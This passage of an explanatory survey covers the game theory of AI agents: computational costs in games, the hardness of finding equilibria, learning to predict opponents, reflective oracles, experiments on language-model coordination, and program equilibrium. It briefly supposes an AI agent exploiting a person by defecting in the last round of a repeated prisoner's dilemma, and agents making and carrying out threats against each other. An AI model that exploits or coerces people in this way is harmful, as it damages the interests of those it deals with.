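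To prove this, suppose that two programs form an equilibrium and one of them randomises. Before the complexity charge, its expected payoff is an average of what its actions earn against the opponent. At least one of those actions must do as well as the average, so the player could choose that action every time and lower its complexity charge by 1. Both programs in an equilibrium must therefore be deterministic. But then at least one player is not winning, and that player can switch to the action that beats its opponent's without increasing its charge, so the two programs are not an equilibrium.

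Halpern and Pass describe the better deterministic program as the one that beats the opponent's most likely action, but this is not always the best reply. Against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 35%, paper earns 0.05 on average and rock earns 0.10. The proof still holds, because it only requires that some deterministic program does at least as well as randomising, which is always true.

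The argument works for any charge on randomising, however small. A player who randomises in equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it randomises over, so with even a small charge it does better by playing one of them with certainty. In the coin-matching game, there was still an equilibrium after a small bonus was added for showing heads, because the opponent could adjust its probabilities to offset the bonus. The opponent cannot offset a charge on randomising itself in this way.

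The game still has an approximate equilibrium. If randomising lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 compared with not randomising, and both players choose each of the three actions with equal probability, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching strategy. The lack of an exact equilibrium therefore matters little when randomising lowers payoffs only slightly.

A game may have no exact equilibrium even if the first 10,000 steps of every program are free. A program that tosses fair coins a limited number of times can only produce probabilities that are fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so it cannot play rock, paper and scissors with probability exactly 1/3 each. It can come extremely close by tossing two coins, assigning one move to each of three of the four results, and tossing again on the fourth. If it gives up after 10,000 tosses and plays rock, its probabilities are off by less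 than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

### When an equilibrium exists again

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free, the players choose among finitely many deterministic programs and mixtures of them, there are finitely many types, and a computer can calculate the payoffs and probabilities. Randomising is free if picking a program at random reduces a player's payoff no more than picking it directly, though running the program may still reduce the payoff.

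The first step is to treat each deterministic program as a pure strategy, with its costs included in the payoff. Nash's theorem then gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The second step is to show that a program can carry out the mixing, even though some games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities. Halpern and Pass show that at least one equilibrium has probabilities that a computer can calculate to any precision. A program can then draw random binary digits until they determine which action to take. With probability 1, this takes finitely many digits.

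Software can probably meet this condition more easily than people can, because people are bad at randomising. Professional tennis players, for instance, switch between serving left and right too often.

Imperfect randomness can also be good enough if the opponent has too little computing power to exploit it profitably. Software often uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. Suppose no program the opponent can run predicts the next bit with probability above 1/2 + ε. An opponent who wins 1 for a correct guess and loses 1 for a wrong one then gains at most 2ε a round on average. If guessing costs more than that, not guessing is a best response. The equilibrium lasts only until an opponent has enough computing power to predict the sequence.

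### Cooperation when memory is expensive

Halpern and Pass use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Suppose two players play this game N times and both know N. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to lose by defecting, so both defect. The same is then true of the round before, and so on back to the first round. In experiments, however, people often cooperate.

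A player using the strategy tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2. But a program has to count the rounds to do this, and counting takes memory. Tit for tat needs no memory in this model, because each program receives the other player's previous move as an input.

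Let α be the charge for using memory, and suppose payoffs in round m are multiplied by δᵐ, so that later rounds matter less. Both players playing tit for tat is an equilibrium if N is more than 2, δ is between 0.5 and 1, and

α ≥ 2δᴺ.

The right-hand side is the value of defecting in the last round. With δ = 0.9 and a memory charge of 0.1, the condition holds for games of 29 rounds or more. A program without memory can't do better by defecting earlier, since it gains 2 in one round and loses at least 6 in the next.

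Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because always defecting needs no memory and is the best reply to itself. The penalty for using memory therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. The penalty also has to apply to both players. If using memory lowers only one player's payoff, the other cooperates until the last round and then defects, while the first keeps playing tit for tat. An AI agent that can count rounds with almost no effort could exploit a person in this way.

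Without discounting, the last defection is worth 2 however long the game is, so the charge would have to be at least 2. Halpern and Pass suggest testing this explanation by showing people a counter of the rounds remaining. If people then cooperate less, keeping track of the round without the counter probably took effort.

### What information is worth and what it costs to send

Treating computation as a cost also changes the value of information. Suppose a valuable secret is in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to reveal the first 20. In the standard theory these digits are worth nothing, because they don't change the probabilities of the secret's possible values. But they reduce the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million. A debater who points the judge to the flawed step in a long calculation helps in the same way, since the judge could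 in principle have found the step alone.

Honest reporting may require too much computation. Designers of voting systems and auctions rely on the revelation principle, under which anything they can achieve in an equilibrium can also be achieved in one where everyone truthfully reports their whole type. Halpern and Pass give a counterexample. Two players each hold a number of 1,000 binary digits. The numbers are either identical or agree in at most 10 places. The players must work out which is true, and each can send a mediator at most 11 digits. Sending the first 11 digits is enough, because they cannot all match if the numbers differ. Reporting the whole number would break the limit, so truthfully reporting everything is not an equilibrium with any mediator. People face a similar limit when an AI system is meant to learn their preferences, because nobody can report everything they want.

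### What machine games leave free

Halpern and Pass acknowledge that in their model, running a program lowers a player's utility, but finding out which program is best does not. The players also know how much running each program would lower their utility. These assumptions suit players with long experience of a game, but not an agent that has to decide how to approach a new problem. Halpern and Pass suggest an extension in which a player starts with a few programs it understands, including one called "thinking" that produces more programs to choose from. The player could stop thinking when further alternatives no longer seem worth the effort.

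The framework is also so flexible that an analyst can make any computable strategies dominant by assigning high enough costs to every alternative. Halpern and Pass reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not optimal because switching is a burden. That may be so, but an analyst can use a machine game to make predictions only if someone has measured the costs separately. This should be easier for AI systems, whose running time and memory use are recorded.

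### Why equilibria are hard to find

Suppose now that computation doesn't reduce the players' payoffs, and someone wants to calculate an equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists but provides no fast way to find it.

Suppose a maze has 2¹⁰⁰ numbered rooms, each with at most one entrance and at most one exit, and a short program gives the neighbours of any room. You start in a room that has an exit but no entrance, and you have to find a dead end. There must be one, because the maze is finite and the corridor can never lead back into itself. But walking there could take nearly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and nobody knows a method that is always fast.

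PPAD is the class of search problems that can be translated into such a maze. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that one can turn any game into a maze whose dead ends reveal an equilibrium, and any such maze into a game whose equilibria reveal a dead end. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly. The better-known idea of NP-completeness doesn't fit because it concerns yes-or-no questions, and the answer to "does this game have an equilibrium?" is always yes.

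Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, review known results on how hard it is to find a Nash equilibrium. The problem is PPAD-complete even for symmetric two-player games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. With three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so a computer can only approximate them. Allowing a small error does not make the problem easier if the error has to shrink in proportion to an inverse power of the game's size.

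PPAD-completeness shows that finding equilibria is as hard as any problem in PPAD, but it doesn't show that PPAD itself is hard. Some of the evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bitansky and colleagues that PPAD is hard if two problems used in cryptography are hard, one of which is solving linear equations that contain small random errors. A fast method for finding equilibria would therefore show that at least one of these two problems is not as hard as assumed.

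These hardness results concern the worst case, and many particular games are easy to solve. Two-player zero-sum games are always easy relative to the size of their payoff table. Debate and the preference game between language models are both zero-sum. They are difficult because they have far too many strategies to list and because a debater may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, not because of PPAD-completeness. The game between the competing assistants is not zero-sum, so it may be hard even relative to the size of its payoff table.

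### Approximate equilibria

If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain more than ε by switching to another strategy. Here ε is an absolute amount of payoff, whereas in delegation games it was a share of what the agent could still achieve.

For two players, ε = 1/2 is easy to reach:

1. Pick any action for the first player.
2. Let the second player choose a best response to it.
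3. Let the first player play its original action half the time and a best response to the second player's action the other half.

The first player plays a best response half the time, so it can gain at most 1/2 by switching. The second player's action is a best response to what the first player does half the time, so it can also gain at most 1/2.

More elaborate methods lowered this error to 0.34 in 2008, 1/3 in 2023 and about 0.31 in 2026. With an error of 0.31, a player might still gain nearly a third of the payoff range by deviating. For three players, the best known guarantee is an error of 1/2. The guarantees approach 1 as the number of players grows, and any strategies would satisfy a bound of 1.

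An algorithm can achieve a smaller error if it runs for longer. For any fixed ε, there is an approximate equilibrium in which each player picks uniformly at random from a short list of actions, so a computer can find one by trying all the short lists. This takes roughly n^(log n) steps for n actions, which is called quasipolynomial time. With 1,000 actions, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

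Rubinstein showed in 2016 that, for some small fixed ε, two-player games cannot be solved much faster than this if a hypothesis called PPAD-ETH is true. The hypothesis states that finding the dead end in the maze takes time nearly exponential in the length of the program describing the maze. Deng and colleagues extend the result to every ε below 1 for games with enough players. Their result holds even if the strategies only have to satisfy a fixed share of the players, such as a tenth.

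Their proof turns a small game into a larger one with payoffs of 0 and 1. The players' average payoff in the larger game is close to 0 whatever they do, but each of them could get nearly 1 by deviating unless their strategies reveal an approximate equilibrium of the small game. Even a very loose equilibrium of the larger game therefore reveals an approximate equilibrium of the small one.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

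The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three of them. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)) steps, and Anthropic then published its own refutation. But *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that methods of this kind gain nothing for general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

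Many proofs that a problem is hard assumed ETH. Fortnow points out that their conclusions may still be true, although they now need another proof. The main results on equilibria mostly assumed something else:

| Result | What it assumes | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding a nearly exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete** | Nothing | Unaffected |
| **Some many-player games require exponentially many payoff queries or messages** | Nothing | Unaffected |
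| **Two players, some small fixed error: quasipolynomial time** | PPAD-ETH | Still stands |
| **Enough players, any fixed error below 1: quasipolynomial time** | PPAD-ETH | Still stands |
| **Two players, an approximate equilibrium with nearly the best total payoff: quasipolynomial time** | ETH | Needs a new assumption |

The new algorithms are consistent with PPAD-ETH, whose "nearly exponential" lower bound already allows for savings of a few factors of log n in the exponent. Deng and colleagues note that the algorithms save no more than that. A version without this allowance would now be false, because the maze problem can be written as a 3-SAT problem of about the same size.

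The last row comes from Braverman, Ko and Weinstein, who showed in 2015 that finding an approximate equilibrium with close to the highest total payoff takes quasipolynomial time if ETH is true. If ETH is false, a slightly weaker bound probably still holds under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only algorithms that take 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some fixed ε above 0. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that proofs which translate 3-SAT into another problem generally still work under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent. The paper does not discuss equilibria, but its theorem covers translations of the kind that Braverman and colleagues used. If the Satisfiability Hypothesis is also false, then so is PPAD-ETH.

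The results about queries and messages don't depend on any such hypothesis. They apply when each player at first knows only its own payoffs. In some games with many players, the players must then exchange an amount of information that grows exponentially with their number to reach even an approximate equilibrium, however fast their computers are.

AI has also strengthened the case that equilibria are hard to find. In 2026 OpenAI proved the PCP for PPAD conjecture. Earlier work had assumed it to show that approximate equilibria are hard to find in networks where each player has two actions and interacts with only three others, even if some players are allowed to be far from a best response.

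### Why correlated equilibria are easier

Correlated equilibria, in which a mediator recommends actions, are easier to compute. In the meeting game from the beginning, let p(MT) be the probability that the mediator sends the first assistant to Monday and the second to Tuesday, and so on. The assistants obey if

- 5·p(MM) ≥ 3·p(MT) and 3·p(TT) ≥ 5·p(TM), for the first assistant
- 3·p(MM) ≥ p(TM) and p(TT) ≥ 3·p(MT), for the second.

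These conditions are linear, since each only compares multiples of the unknown probabilities. Standard methods can solve them in polynomial time, and can also find the solution with the highest total payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, the assistants must also choose independently, which in this game adds the condition p(MM)·p(TT) = p(MT)·p(TM). This condition multiplies unknowns together, and conditions of this kind make Nash equilibria hard to find in general.

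Players can also learn to play a correlated equilibrium without anyone calculating it. In regret matching, a method Hart and Mas-Colell published in 2000, each player works out how much more it would have earned if it had replaced one action with another in every past round where it chose the first. The greater this regret, the more likely the player is to switch to the second action.

Suppose the first assistant booked Monday in all ten rounds, while the second booked Monday in three and Tuesday in seven. The first earned 3 − 7 = −4. Booking Tuesday in all ten rounds would have earned it −12 + 14 = 2, so its total regret is 6, and it becomes more likely to switch to Tuesday.

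If every player's average regret of this kind shrinks to zero, the record of past play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. This is because a player has no regret exactly when it would have no reason to disobey a mediator who drew recommendations at random from that record. Each player only needs to know its own payoffs and what the others did. With good algorithms, average regret falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

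As in fictitious play, only the record of play converges. The process need not lead to good outcomes, and in the prisoner's dilemma it leads to mutual defection. Some learning methods guarantee only that a player would not have done better by choosing one fixed action in every round. They lead to the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria, which can include actions that are never a best response.

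### Equilibria designed for bounded agents

Another approach redefines equilibrium to describe agents who choose imperfectly, as in quantal response. *Free-Energy Equilibria*, a 2024 workshop paper, also allows for agents that differ in how rational they are and that have mistaken beliefs about the world. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) develops the idea, treating a decision as a trade-off between gaining utility and the mental effort of departing from earlier beliefs and habits.

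In the simplest case, an agent has a habit π₀, which gives the probability of each action before it thinks about the decision. It then chooses action a with probability

π(a) = π₀(a)·exp(βU(a)) / Σ π₀(b)·exp(βU(b)),

where U(a) is the action's expected utility, the sum runs over all the actions b, and β measures how cheaply the agent can depart from its habit. If the habit is to choose evenly, this is quantal response. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and β is 2. An agent with an even habit picks the better action 88% of the time. An agent that habitually picks it only 10% of the time raises this to just 45%.

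In a free-energy equilibrium, every agent makes the best such trade-off given what the others do. In this simple case with finitely many actions, an equilibrium always exists, because each agent has exactly one best policy and it changes smoothly as the others' policies change. Rock-paper-scissors therefore has an equilibrium even when computation has a cost. For example, if both players habitually choose each move equally often, they keep doing so in equilibrium. Whether costs destroy an equilibrium therefore depends on which behaviour they penalise.

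Some of these equilibria are also easier to compute. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi showed in 2025 that if agents are sufficiently risk-averse and imprecise, a computer can efficiently find an equilibrium of this kind in every finite game, given its payoff table, and in games that move between states for a limited number of rounds. Because of these conditions, the result doesn't contradict the hardness of finding Nash equilibria. For example, an agent with 10 actions and an ordinary quantal response with λ = 230 loses at most about 0.01 through imprecision, so an equilibrium among such agents is nearly a Nash equilibrium and can be just as hard to find.

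In return, these concepts lose the guarantee that no player can gain by switching strategies. A bounded agent at a free-energy equilibrium could often do better, and its developer may replace it with a more capable model that does. Predictions based on the limits of today's agents may therefore not hold for their successors. The analyst also has to specify each agent's habit, precision and beliefs about the world, and with enough freedom to adjust these, the analyst can fit almost any behaviour.

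A cost of departing from habit also differs from a cost of computing. In the formula above, answering "prime" costs the same whether the number has 10 digits or 1,000, and the agent's expected utilities already reflect whatever it could work out. The approach also doesn't help with incomplete preferences. *Free-Energy Equilibria* represents what an agent wants as a single probability distribution that makes better futures more likely, and such a distribution ranks every possible future against every other.

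## Agents that must learn to predict one another

Usually nobody tells agents which equilibrium to play, so they have to find one by watching what the others do. With regret matching, the record of past play approaches a correlated equilibrium, but the players may never settle on fixed strategies. Players who explicitly predict one another and best-respond to those predictions sometimes do better.

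### A grain of truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gave conditions under which players who learn to predict one another converge to an equilibrium. The players repeat a game forever, see every past move and know their own payoffs. Each starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the others' possible strategies, and updates it by Bayes' rule. A strategy here is a rule for the whole repeated game, such as tit for tat.

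A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives any positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. If every player's prior contains one, their predictions of future play become accurate. Each player then best-responds to nearly correct predictions, so their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A tiny prior probability is enough because the true strategy gains weight whenever it predicts better than the alternatives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites a standard bound on a player's total prediction error over the game, which is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the true strategy's prior probability. If w is one in a million, the expected total is at most about 20 bits. The prior must be above zero, however, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

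Some small sets of strategies guarantee a grain of truth. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round or until someone defects, and will then defect forever. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to the possible rounds, its best response is a strategy of the same kind. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

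*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that adding tit for tat to this set breaks the guarantee. For example, after both players have defected, a player may want to cooperate once to find out whether its opponent is unforgiving or playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that.

### Why best responses escape

The difficulty is clearer in the coin-matching game. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability, and at first considers every probability equally likely. After seeing six heads in ten rounds, the first player puts the chance of another head at 7/12. It wants to match, so it shows heads for certain. The second player reasons the same way and also makes a definite choice, unless it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails.

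Each player therefore expects an opponent that randomises, but faces one whose choices are determined by the history of play. Neither player considers the strategy the other actually uses. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) uses a similar example to show how hard it is to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition.

Adding the missing strategies to the set rarely helps, because players who consider a larger set have new best responses, which may also be missing from it. Limited computation makes this worse. A player that considers every program running for up to a million steps a round needs far more than a million steps to work out what they would all do, so its own strategy is too slow to be in the set.

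### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that the problem is general. His result, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, concerns repeated games in which no action is dominant and an opponent can exploit a predictable player. In such games, no set of strategies has all four of these properties:

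- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** making a simple change to a strategy in the set, such as swapping heads and tails, gives another strategy in the set.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomises, the set also has a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising strategy takes with more than some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a near-best response in the set.

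To see the conflict in the coin-matching game, suppose the set contains a deterministic near-best response for the first player, who wants to match. By symmetry, it also contains a strategy for the second player that makes the same calculation and shows the opposite side. The first player must be able to learn to predict this opponent. But if it did, it would start matching the opponent's coin, which the opponent's strategy prevents.

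Foster and Young's own result does not depend on what the players believe or how they learn. In their example, the coins determine who buys the other an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. Chance draws these payoffs once, from a continuous range. For players who care only about the current round, the argument runs as follows:

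1. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, given its prediction.
2. For any one prediction, this requires an exact coincidence among the player's payoffs. Only finitely many histories are possible by a given round, so there are only finitely many predictions, and the probability of such a coincidence is zero.
3. Both players therefore choose a definite side.
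4. If both predicted well, each would know the other's choice, and one of them would want to switch. At least one player must therefore be predicting badly.

Foster and Young extend this argument to players who plan ahead. They also note that the frequencies of heads and tails could still approach an equilibrium, as in fictitious play, even though the players never learn to predict each other. The argument doesn't apply to the meeting game, where two assistants can both predict "Monday", book Monday and be right.

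### Reflective oracles

Players who try to predict each other by running each other's programs never finish, because the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this regress with an imaginary device, an oracle that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle obeys four rules:

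- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer either way, at random.
- If the program might run forever without any output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs and answers accordingly.

The third rule prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always returned the same answer, that answer would be false. If it instead returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the rule allows both answers.

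Suppose the two coin players each ask the oracle whether the other is more likely to show heads. If the answer is yes, the first player shows heads and the second shows tails. If it is no, they do the opposite. If the second player were more likely to show heads, the first would show heads for certain. The second would learn this from the oracle and show tails for certain, which is a contradiction. Assuming the second is more likely to show tails leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle must therefore answer yes or no at random with equal probability, so each player shows heads half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium. Neither player has to choose to randomize, because the oracle's answers are already random.

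In more complicated games, a player compares actions a and b by writing a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2, where V is the expected future payoff on a scale from 0 to 1. The player then asks whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action a if the answer is yes.

### A large set with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues consider every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can compute, which includes every strategy that an ordinary program can compute. A player can list all these programs and give each a positive probability. A program with the oracle can work out the predictions that follow from these probabilities and a best response to them, so the best response is on the list too. Players with such priors therefore have a grain of truth about each other, meaning that each gives positive probability to the strategy the other actually uses.

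Wyeth and colleagues revised this work and proved that Bayesian players with these priors converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable repeated game whose rules they know. In the coin-matching game, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads about half the time.

This does not contradict Nachbar's result because the set lacks purity. It contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what program number t would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the set is one of these numbered programs, so in at least one round it takes an action that this contrary strategy would never take.

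Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because the payoffs cannot be arbitrary real numbers and the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. The restriction on payoffs is minor, since software stores numbers with finite precision anyway. The adjustment of beliefs is harder to accept as a model of real agents, which have no such oracle.

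Bayesian players who don't know the rules of their game can get stuck in routines they could improve on. Leike and colleagues describe a game in which two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. The first player repeats "heads, heads, tails" and the second always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round if the other kept its routine, the first by always showing heads and the second by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern. But each believes that leaving its routine would probably mean earning nothing ever again, so neither experiments, and neither sees anything that would correct that belief.

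Thompson sampling avoids this trap. The player picks a hypothesis about its surroundings at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If all players do this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in any computable game, even if they did not know at first that other players existed. However, the guarantee compares a player only with the best it can still achieve, so a player that ruined its prospects by experimenting could also satisfy it.

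### What the oracle would take in practice

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A program for a limit-computable number produces guesses that approach the right answer, but unlike a program for a computable number, it can't stop at a requested precision because it never shows how close its guesses are. For example, a program can guess whether another program will ever stop by answering "no" until that program stops, and "yes" from then on. Its guess is eventually right and stays right, but it never shows whether a "no" is final.

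Leike and colleagues' algorithm approximates an oracle by building a table of answers to the first k possible questions, with probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It checks the table by running the relevant programs for k steps, then adds another question, backtracking if no addition is consistent. Each entry eventually settles, but an agent that has to act now can't tell whether the entries it needs have settled. There are about 10³⁰ possible tables for the first ten questions, although the algorithm doesn't have to try them all.

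The players also have to use the same oracle. In the meeting game, one reflective oracle could lead both assistants to book Monday, and another could lead both to book Tuesday. If the first assistant used the Tuesday oracle and the second used the Monday one, they would book different days and get −4 and −1. A shared oracle therefore determines in advance which equilibrium the players reach. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

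### Language models that guess a strategy and respond

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) adapts Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to language models. Because these models' choices are partly random, Kang assumes that an agent considers a set of strategies its opponent might be using, draws one according to its current beliefs, and best-responds to that one. This replaces the assumption that the agent always best-responds to its beliefs as a whole.

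Suppose an agent assigns probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to its opponent's possible strategies, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the agent draws one strategy from this distribution and plays a best response to it, then by its own estimate it loses at most 1 − Σpᵢ² in expected payoff compared with best responding to the whole distribution. This bound is 0.18 when two strategies have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 when they have 99% and 1%. The possible loss therefore shrinks as the agent becomes surer of its opponent's strategy.

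The theorem for these agents has four main assumptions:

- The menu is finite and includes the strategy the opponent really uses.
- The evidence eventually leaves only strategies that pose the same decision problem as the true one.
- The agent carries out the plan it selects.
- The game is not one like rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent can exploit any predictable action.

With probability 1, play then eventually stays within ε of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The theorem gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

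The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy because the opponent also learns and samples. Its real strategy is its whole learning procedure, which a set of simple rules such as tit for tat may not include. Kang assumes the grain of truth that Leike and colleagues had to construct, and excludes the coin-matching game that made it hard to find.

In the experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, played five repeated games for at least 200 rounds, with 20 runs per condition. The games included a prisoner's dilemma, a contest between firms over promotions, and a market in which a seller can pass off poor goods as good ones. The prompt for each game included a cooperative pattern of play and an instruction to expect the opponent to follow it. Kang compared three ways of choosing an action and scored rounds 190 to 200.

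| Share of rounds that matched | Choose directly | Predict the next move, then respond | Guess a strategy, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any equilibrium, payoffs known** | 0% in one game, 100% in four | 100% | 100% |
| **The cooperative pattern, payoffs known** | 0% | 0% | 99.5% to 100% |
| **Any equilibrium, payoffs learned from noisy rewards** | 69% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 90.5% to 100% |
| **The cooperative pattern, payoffs learned from noisy rewards** | 0% to 10% | 0% to 15% | 73% to 79% |

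"Any equilibrium" is an easy target, since mutual defection counts as success in the prisoner's dilemma. The results for the cooperative pattern support Kang's claim that an agent has to plan beyond the next move to sustain cooperation. But they do not show that language models would find the pattern themselves, because the prompt supplied the pattern and the expectation that the opponent would follow it. The planning also came partly from a procedure built around the model, which simulated a fixed list of strategies and picked the one with the highest payoff. Both players were also copies of the same model with matching instructions, which left little room for disagreement between them.

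### When developers choose different equilibria

Agents from different developers may have no such common starting point. The convergence theorems guarantee that learners reach some equilibrium, but a repeated game usually has very many. If players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each player more than that player can guarantee itself, because the players can threaten to punish anyone who deviates. In the meeting game, each assistant can guarantee itself only −1/4 on average, so a wide range of patterns qualify.

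Suppose two developers agree that it is fair for each employer to get its preferred day half the time, and each trains an assistant against copies of itself. Both assistants learn to alternate between Monday and Tuesday, and one always starts with Monday and the other with Tuesday. Each averages 1.5 with its own copies, and each strategy is part of an equilibrium. But when the two assistants meet, they never book the same day, and each averages −2.5, compared with −1/4 in the worst equilibrium of the single game.

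The assistants could fix this by learning. If each one chose at random after a missed meeting whether to keep its schedule or shift it by a day, they would have an even chance of aligning each time. This is fine when a missed meeting does little harm, but it doesn't help if the assistants meet only once or if the first failure is a disaster.

Agents can also fail because they start with different beliefs. Bayesian games assume that all players share one probability distribution over types, but separately built agents may not. Suppose one agent threatens another with a loss of 100 unless it hands over 20. The target doesn't know whether the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat, and gives in only if it thinks the probability is above 20%. The threatener believes the target puts it at 30%, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The target actually puts it at 10% and refuses.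 The threatener then carries out the threat, the worst outcome for both. In this simple model, a shared prior would have prevented that outcome, because at 10% the threatener would have known that the target would refuse and not made the threat, while at 30% the target would have given in.

Before releasing their agents, developers could agree on the agents' entire learning methods, but developers able to do that might as well build one agent together. They could instead agree on less, such as a bargaining procedure for high-stakes encounters or a formula for calculating shared probabilities from evidence that both agents can see. Averaging probabilities that the agents report would work less well, because the target of a threat gains by understating how credible it finds the threat.

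Coordination also becomes easier if an agent knows how its partner will act, perhaps from reading the partner's source code. In the scheduling example, both assistants average 1.5 if just one of them knows the other's schedule and follows it. Without such knowledge, developers would at least have to test their agents with other developers' agents, because both assistants in the example perform perfectly with copies of themselves and tests with copies would miss the problem.

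## Programs that read one another's source code

Agents that can read each other's source code before they act can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) models this with a game in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

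In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant because a player's choice does not affect the other's. When players submit programs that read one another's source code, a player who submits a different program may also change the opponent's action.

### Matching code exactly

Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the earlier game between two firms sharing a server, the payoffs were 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. When both firms submit Tennenholtz's program, each gets 3. A firm that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so the two programs form an equilibrium.

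This equilibrium is fragile. Adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. In another example, from the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), one programmer writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", and another writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs would defect against each other. Developers would have to agree on the exact text in advance, which is difficult if they build complex agents separately.

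### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more robust program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Mihály Bárász and colleagues published this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), and later work calls such a program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Irrelevant differences in the opponent's code no longer matter. No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as the proof system DupocBot uses proves only true statements.

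It is less clear what happens when two copies of DupocBot meet, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles this. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy:

1. If P has a proof, DupocBot finds it and cooperates, which makes P true.
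2. This follows from DupocBot's code, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
4. Both copies find the proof and cooperate.

A real program can't search through proofs forever, so Andrew Critch extended Löb's theorem to programs that check only proofs up to some length k. He showed that the two copies still cooperate if k is large enough, even though a proof that the other program finds a proof of length k would seem to need more than k characters. The programs don't need to have the same limit.

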